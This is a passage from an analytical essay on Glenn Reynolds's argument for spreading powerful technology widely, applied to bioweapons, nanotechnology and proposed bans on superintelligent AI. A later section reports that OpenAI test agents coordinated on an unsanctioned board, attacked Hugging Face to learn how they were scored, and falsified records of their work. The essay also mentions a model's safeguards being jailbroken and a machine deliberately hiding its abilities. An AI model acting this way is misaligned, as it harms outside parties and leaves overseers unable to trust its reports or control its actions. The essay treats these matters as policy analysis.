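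Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that this strengthens his case. Because viruses are not deadly, more people are willing to write and release them, and everyone else is fairly relaxed about defending against them. People would respond far more intensely to something lethal.

He is probably right about the effort, but some problems remain harder than others. A software company can repair millions of machines overnight and reinstall whatever was lost, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time, and deaths cannot be reversed. Kurzweil's estimate is also an average over many small attacks. Joy was worried about a single very large one, and a low average so far is weak evidence about that risk.

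Kurzweil gave a better answer in *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species*. He observed that people who picture future weapons tend to imagine them used against today's unprepared world, even though defences will have advanced too. He denied that defence is necessarily weaker than attack and said the reality is more complex.

In 2000 Joy asked the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle directly whether biology favours attack or defence. Both men spoke that April at a Stanford symposium on intelligent machines, which the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the best academic debate on the subject in years. The question was awkward for Merkle because his safety proposal works only for machines. In his "broadcast architecture", a replicator carries no instructions for copying itself and must receive them from a secure central server, so one that escapes cannot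 multiply. Kurzweil admired the design but acknowledged that it is impossible in living things, which carry their instructions in every cell.

It was also awkward for Reynolds, who had written in 2001 that it would be a long time, if ever, before anyone could design a nanomachine as deadly as smallpox, and that most of the trouble in the coming decades would come from biological agents. If he was right, his argument depends on defences outpacing attacks in biology first.

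The evidence since then is mixed. An attacker needs only one agent that works and can choose it knowing which vaccines exist. But defenders can use measures that do not depend on which agent is used, such as clean indoor air, good masks and early detection. These measures favour defence if governments put them in place before an attack, but they do little to show that spreading the means of attack is harmless in the meantime.

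### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper gives the most thorough argument against spreading technology widely. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back by un-inventing the technology.

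Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined history, governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from daily life, and Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed.

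Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably settle the gravest conflicts between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

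The danger of a technology depends on how destructive it is as well as how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people who would have access to any technology available to everyone.

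Reynolds relied on prosperity to reduce the number of malicious people. He and Kopel had written in 2000 that nanotechnology would pose little danger in a free, prosperous and peaceful world. Bostrom explains why having fewer malicious people would help less than one might expect. We do not know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose it could be anything from one to a thousand, with each factor of ten equally likely, and a thousand people are willing to attack. Halving them to 500 averts disaster only if it would have taken more than 500, which has about a one in ten chance, so the risk falls by about 10%. If the range extends to a million and a million people are willing, halving their number reduces the risk by only 5%.

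Spreading a technology among governments can also be dangerous, even if none of them is malicious and their power is balanced. During the Cold War, each nuclear rival had submarines that could strike back after an attack, which helped deter the other. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to find and whoever strikes first survives. Two equally armed states in that world would each have reason to attack out of fear of the other.

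The economist Robin Hanson was not convinced, writing in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computers. He also warned against designing policy around very unlikely extremes, as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law". His demand for data is fair, but a record of past attacks would be a poor guide to a technology that arrives suddenly, just as the history of explosives before 1945 showed no trend towards a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

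Reynolds could make a stronger reply by pointing to the dangers of Bostrom's remedy. Stabilising a world where weapons of mass destruction are easy to make would take policing good enough to intercept almost anyone. Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings and officers investigate anything suspicious. He acknowledges that he leaves the drawbacks of such powers largely undiscussed. A government with these powers could also make itself impossible to remove, which is the kind of abuse that spreading technology widely is supposed to prevent. But this reply shows only that the remedy might be as bad as the threat it addresses, and the threat could still be real.

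### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before he could be charged, so no court tested the case. A scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

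If the FBI was right, the case counts against Reynolds's argument. The attacker was a salaried professional in a free and prosperous country, and he learned his skills in defensive research, which fits Joy's warning that defences can themselves be dangerous. Giving thousands more people the same skills and materials would presumably have led to more such attacks.

But the letters also count against the idea that dangerous technology is safe with a small, vetted group, since Ivins had a security clearance and worked in a government laboratory. The defences worked fairly well. Thousands of people who might have been exposed took antibiotics, which existed because doctors had long known the disease. But anthrax does not spread from person to person, and a contagious agent would have left much less time to hand out pills.

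### Asilomar and the Foresight Guidelines

Reynolds's model for regulation was the early history of genetic engineering. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment with a tumour virus and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but agreed to wait after some colleagues feared that it might create an infectious form of cancer. In 1974 leading scientists called for a moratorium on experiments that might produce deadly bacteria or viruses. Researchers generally observed it until a conference at Asilomar in California drew up safety rules in 1975. These rules became the basis of guidelines for research funded by the National Institutes of Health. The guidelines required physical containment, to keep organisms in the laboratory, and biological containment, to ensure that any escaped organisms would die. Many private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

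Reynolds called this the most successful control of a technology in the twentieth century. It was also a small case of relinquishment, because the scientists gave up particular experiments for a few months, in a field where most of them knew one another. Reynolds granted that a similar pause on some specific part of nanotechnology might one day make sense. Kurzweil also accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Joy and his critics differ little on narrow bans of this kind.

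It is less clear how much Asilomar proves. Reynolds stresses that the early fears were exaggerated, and experiments in 1977 showed that bacteria could not fully read the genes of higher animals. Because the danger turned out to be slight, the rules were not tested much. They also dealt with accidents, whereas Reynolds was more worried about abuse. Soviet scientists were applying genetic engineering to weapons in the same decade, and the norms agreed in California did not stop them.

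Reynolds proposed several partial measures against abuse. Governments could license the people who work with the riskiest devices, although thieves and blackmailers would get round licensing, and they could restrict exports. Designers could encrypt a replicator's instructions, limit the number of generations it could produce and make it record any changes to its software. He had most faith in professional culture, because colleagues notice misconduct that officials would miss. He compared professional norms to the expectations that make people wash their hair and mow their lawns. He wanted the law to change in small steps, since strict rules can backfire. For example, tough pollution standards for new cars raise their price and keep older, dirtier ones on the road.

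The Foresight Guidelines, which Reynolds helped draft, put much of this into writing. The version he reprinted in 2001 rules out replicators that can multiply in an uncontrolled natural environment. It also suggests cheaper insurance for developers who certify that they comply, which is close to what Joy proposed in May 2000. According to the Foresight Institute, Reynolds praised the Guidelines in another column at the end of 2001 but said policymakers needed to do much more.

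The drafters repeated the argument that a ban has to be perfect. Yet in the background notes that Reynolds printed with the Guidelines, they defended surprise inspections and stiff penalties by arguing that imperfect enforcement still deters. The two positions can both be true, because developers who submit to inspection keep working and can build defences. But Reynolds's side accepted imperfect enforcement of the controls it proposed.

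The Guidelines are much harder to reconcile with *An Army of Davids*. Their seventh development principle would restrict the means of developing molecular manufacturing, whenever possible, to "responsible actors" who have agreed to follow the rules. Only the finished products would be available to everyone. A family could own a car made of diamond but not the machinery to design and build whatever it liked. It would be rich, as Reynolds hoped, but it would lack the powers of a state and could do little to check a government or company that had them. Merkle's broadcast architecture has the same drawback, since whoever runs the central server can switch off everyone else's machines. Reynolds touched on the problem in 2003, when he recommended open-source designs as more robust but added that they "may conflict to some degree" with other controls.

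The two positions fit together best if they are read as successive stages. Reynolds writes of "mature nanotechnology" in the book, and in his first reply to Joy he conceded that attackers might have the advantage early on. Developers could therefore keep the most dangerous tools within a fairly large group of competing firms and laboratories while defences were weak, and release them as the defences improved. That would avoid a monopoly without giving everyone the tools at once. Reynolds never proposed such a timetable, and he did not say who would judge which developers were responsible or when the defences were good enough.

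## Whether the argument holds for superintelligent AI

A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, is a harder case for Reynolds's argument than the replicator, because it could do enormous harm without anyone misusing it.

### What Reynolds has said about intelligent machines

In 2001 Reynolds wrote that superintelligent machines were unlikely to take over the world, and that a glance at the headlines should dispel the belief that superior intelligence secures world domination. Two years later he added an example from James Branch Cabell's novel *Jurgen*, whose hero, proud of his own cleverness, meets the being who made things as they are and finds him all-powerful but rather slow and needlessly fussy. Reynolds suggested that scientists see intellect as the key to power because they are proudest of it. He called these points "quibbles",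 though, and in the same article he counted AI that could threaten humanity among the fears with some rational basis.

Reynolds is right about rulers, but his observation proves little about superintelligent AI. Politicians differ only slightly in intelligence from the people they govern, so charm, money and luck can decide who wins. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is much wider, and chimpanzees now survive largely where people let them. People owe that dominance to cooperation and accumulated knowledge as well as individual intelligence, but software that runs in thousands of copies could have those advantages too.

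George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, has a more practical doubt. Blogging as geohot (2026), he argues in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* that intelligence is currently the bottleneck for only a few things. Manufacturers have to deal with wrong parts, random failures and slow ships, and thinking harder doesn't make a ship go faster. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could take over the world overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines could ever do so. Hotz himself thinks that they, or some hybrid, will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

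Reynolds has become more worried about AI since 2003. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robot That Passes the Turing Test* (2021) passes on his joking advice to fear the robot that deliberately fails the test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The joke depends on a machine hiding its abilities, which is dangerous even if no human intends harm.

Reynolds's fullest treatment is *Seductive AI*, a 48-page book published in May 2026, which argues that people have worried about violent domination while already starting down a path of "soft oppression". According to the Washington Examiner's *Do we want ChatGPT to seduce us?* (2026), he describes sex robots more attractive than any human, digital companions that displace friends, and chatbots that flatter their users. He thinks the robots alone could reduce births enough to "virtually end humanity as we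 know it" within a couple of generations. Interviewed for The Blaze's *People are 'losing contact with objective reality,' warns Glenn 'Instapundit' Reynolds*, he said that raw brain power is not the best way to manipulate people, and that machines improve every year while people's ability to see through them does not.

The book reverses Reynolds's 2003 argument that the weak link between intellect and power is reassuring. If a machine can gain power over people without being brilliant, that weak link is no comfort, and the danger may arrive well before superintelligence.

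Reynolds's main remedy is a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a lawyer or trustee owes a client. AI companies would have to act in their users' interests, disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidences, and courts would hold them liable for a chatbot's breaches as if an employee had committed them. He also wants people to value what is distinctively human. This is modest regulation, like what he recommended for nanotechnology. It suits the harm done by a flattering chatbot, where there is an owner and an identifiable victim, but no court could compensate anyone for a catastrophe on the scale Joy feared.

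In February 2026 Reynolds also published an essay on the website HotAir, *Is The Singularity Here?* The singularity is the point at which technology has changed society so much that earlier predictions are likely to fail. Reynolds observed that AI had advanced further than anyone except possibly Kurzweil expected, while nanotechnology was fulfilling its promises much more slowly than people had hoped. He thus acknowledged that AI, which he had treated briefly, had overtaken nanotechnology, which he had written about at length. A hostile blog post, *Glenn Reynolds Jumps The Shark At Warp Speed*, attributed both a yes and a no to him on the question in his title.

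Reynolds does not appear to have said publicly whether governments should ban or pause advanced AI. Folks, reviewing the book for the *University Bookman*, stresses that Reynolds is not a Luddite calling for AI's elimination and that he avoids judging whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Others have applied similar arguments to AI. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, responded to calls for a moratorium on building data centres. He wrote that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that slowing down would let China write the rules.

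### Whether inspectors could find a forbidden project

Reynolds's argument about concealment relied on cheap microscopes that laboratories could build for themselves. Companies train the most capable AI models in data centres, which are much harder to hide. The one that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 started with 100,000 specialised processors (GPUs) and needed as much electricity as a small city. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and they all depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Even Koopman and Frazier (2026), who oppose a moratorium, wrote in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI."

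On this point AI resembles uranium enrichment, which Reynolds used as an example of something inspectors can find. The timing is also better than he expected for nanotechnology, because the large data centres already exist and superintelligence does not.

Inspectors could find a data centre more easily than they could tell what its computers are doing. The same machines can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to records or monitoring equipment on the chips. Companies would then object, as Kopel and Reynolds did to biological inspections, that foreign inspectors might steal their secrets.

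The computing needed for training is also falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 after two years and about 100 after less than seven. A limit that covers only giant data centres would therefore work for a few years and then gradually fail.

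Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and they propose a far stricter limit. According to a critical review from *Reason* carried by Magzter, they would ban owning more than eight of the best GPUs without oversight and make AI research a crime. The two measures support each other, because the computing power needed to build advanced AI falls largely as a result of research. But a limit of eight chips would apply to university departments and small businesses, and enforcing it would take the kind of surveillance that Reynolds thought the public would reject.

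Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are a further difficulty. The security specialist Bruce Schneier estimates that they are less than a year behind the leading models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, expects that once such models can run capable agents, companies will lose the control they have through their own platforms, and only the supply of computing power will limit how far the agents spread.

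No government can recall model files that people have already copied. Those models are not superintelligent, so a ban on training could still stop someone from building one that is. But a secret project could start from a downloaded model and have much less work left to do. Schneier therefore thinks a ban would at best delay the problem briefly, though he adds in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the delay might be useful if society used the time well.

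### Open release and Project Glasswing

An open-weight release comes close to what Reynolds recommended in *An Army of Davids*. Everyone gets the model, no company can withdraw it, and outsiders can find its faults. But attackers get it on the same day as defenders, and they can remove any safeguards the developer trained into it.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too good at hacking. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first.

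On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model. People got round the safeguards within days, according to the title of Schneier's article. Defenders in the programme therefore had about two months before the public could use a comparably powerful model, and probably rather longer before anyone could download one without restrictions.

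Glasswing was an attempt to shorten Reynolds's window of vulnerability by giving defenders a head start, without slowing research. This approach suits software because patches reach users much faster than vaccines do. A few months' warning would help much less against an engineered virus.

Reynolds would have reason to dislike that a private company chose who counted as a responsible defender in the programme, and that any organisation it left out had to wait. Including more organisations would reduce the company's power but make a leak more likely. Both policies also assume that people control the model, since a head start doesn't help defenders if the model they are using is the attacker.

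### When responsible developers lose control

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. They were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models.

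Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of faults in the test, and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, concluded that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records examined contained small falsifications.

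The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. These limits make the exact figures less certain but hardly affect the main finding.

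Reynolds's premise that the real problem is abuse does not fit this case. The agents belonged to a leading American developer, which was testing them partly to understand their dangers. No rogue state or terrorist was involved. Reynolds wanted responsible people to have a powerful technology first so that they could build defences, but having it first does not protect anyone from a system its developers cannot control.

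The agents were pursuing test scores, not power over people. In a progress report published before the incident became known, METR (2026) said that agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, but that it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The attack doesn't contradict that finding, but it shows that a narrow aim can lead to serious harm to outsiders, and a more capable system would have more ways to cause it.

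Spreading the technology more widely would not obviously help. In Reynolds's neighbourhood, well-armed residents keep one another in check. OpenAI had meant to keep hundreds of agents apart, but they cooperated, and one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. These agents all belonged to one company and had the same goal, so systems with different owners might behave differently. But if each developer of a superintelligence had an independent 1% chance of losing control of it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one losing control would be about 5% with five developers and 40% with fifty.

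### Rogue developers and rival states

Proposals to ban superintelligence have moved from open letters into Congress. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it.

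On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill later that month, amid calls from industry and government for a pause, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

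Opponents of a ban can reply, much as Reynolds did, that it would stop only careful developers. Their case is strongest if the first controllable superintelligence could stop every dangerous one that came later. Let *c* be the chance that careful developers lose control of their superintelligence, *s* the chance that somebody builds one despite a ban, and *r* the chance that the illegal one causes a catastrophe. On that assumption, the risk of catastrophe is *c* without a ban and *s* × *r* with one.

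If *c*, the chance of catastrophe without a ban, is zero, Reynolds is right and the ban can only add danger. But if a forbidden project has a 10% chance of succeeding (*s*) and success would certainly end in catastrophe, the ban is safer whenever *c* is above 10%. The need for large data centres and scarce chips keeps *s* low at first, but cheaper training raises it later. Supporters of a ban therefore have to use the delay to reduce *c*. Some opponents doubt they can, because researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them.

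The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's politics. A superintelligence able to stop all its rivals would give its owner a more complete monopoly than any he warned against. If nobody had such power, the careless developers could still build a superintelligence later, so building one first would protect people much less.

Rival states are a more serious problem for supporters of a treaty than small groups of outlaws, because a state can build a data centre and refuse to let inspectors in. The supporters' best answer is that a state gains nothing by winning a race to build something it cannot control. Soviet leaders could hope to benefit from secret biological weapons, but a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have its own reason to keep to the treaty.

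Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if others did. The press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "absolutely in favor of trying" on that condition. It also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. *AI 2040*, a plan by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, has the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence, according to Lawfare, which had him on its podcast to discuss it.

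This answer's weak point is that governments may disagree about *c*. A leader who thinks his own engineers can keep control will see an enormous prize, and a treaty that holds back everyone else will make it look larger, as Reynolds and Kopel argued about germ weapons. Systems just short of superintelligence would also be valuable to armies and companies, so a state could have good reasons to approach the forbidden line without meaning to cross it. An American ban that took effect before any treaty would have to rely on other countries following its example, which the Soviet Union did not do in 1969.

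Reynolds's problem of definition also applies to superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The word usually means something much more capable, so the ban could cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. Legislators could set a higher threshold, but a test of ability can show that a system exceeds it only after somebody has built the system. To stop a project earlier, regulators would have to limit something they can measure in advance, such as computing power, and keep lowering the limit as training became more efficient.
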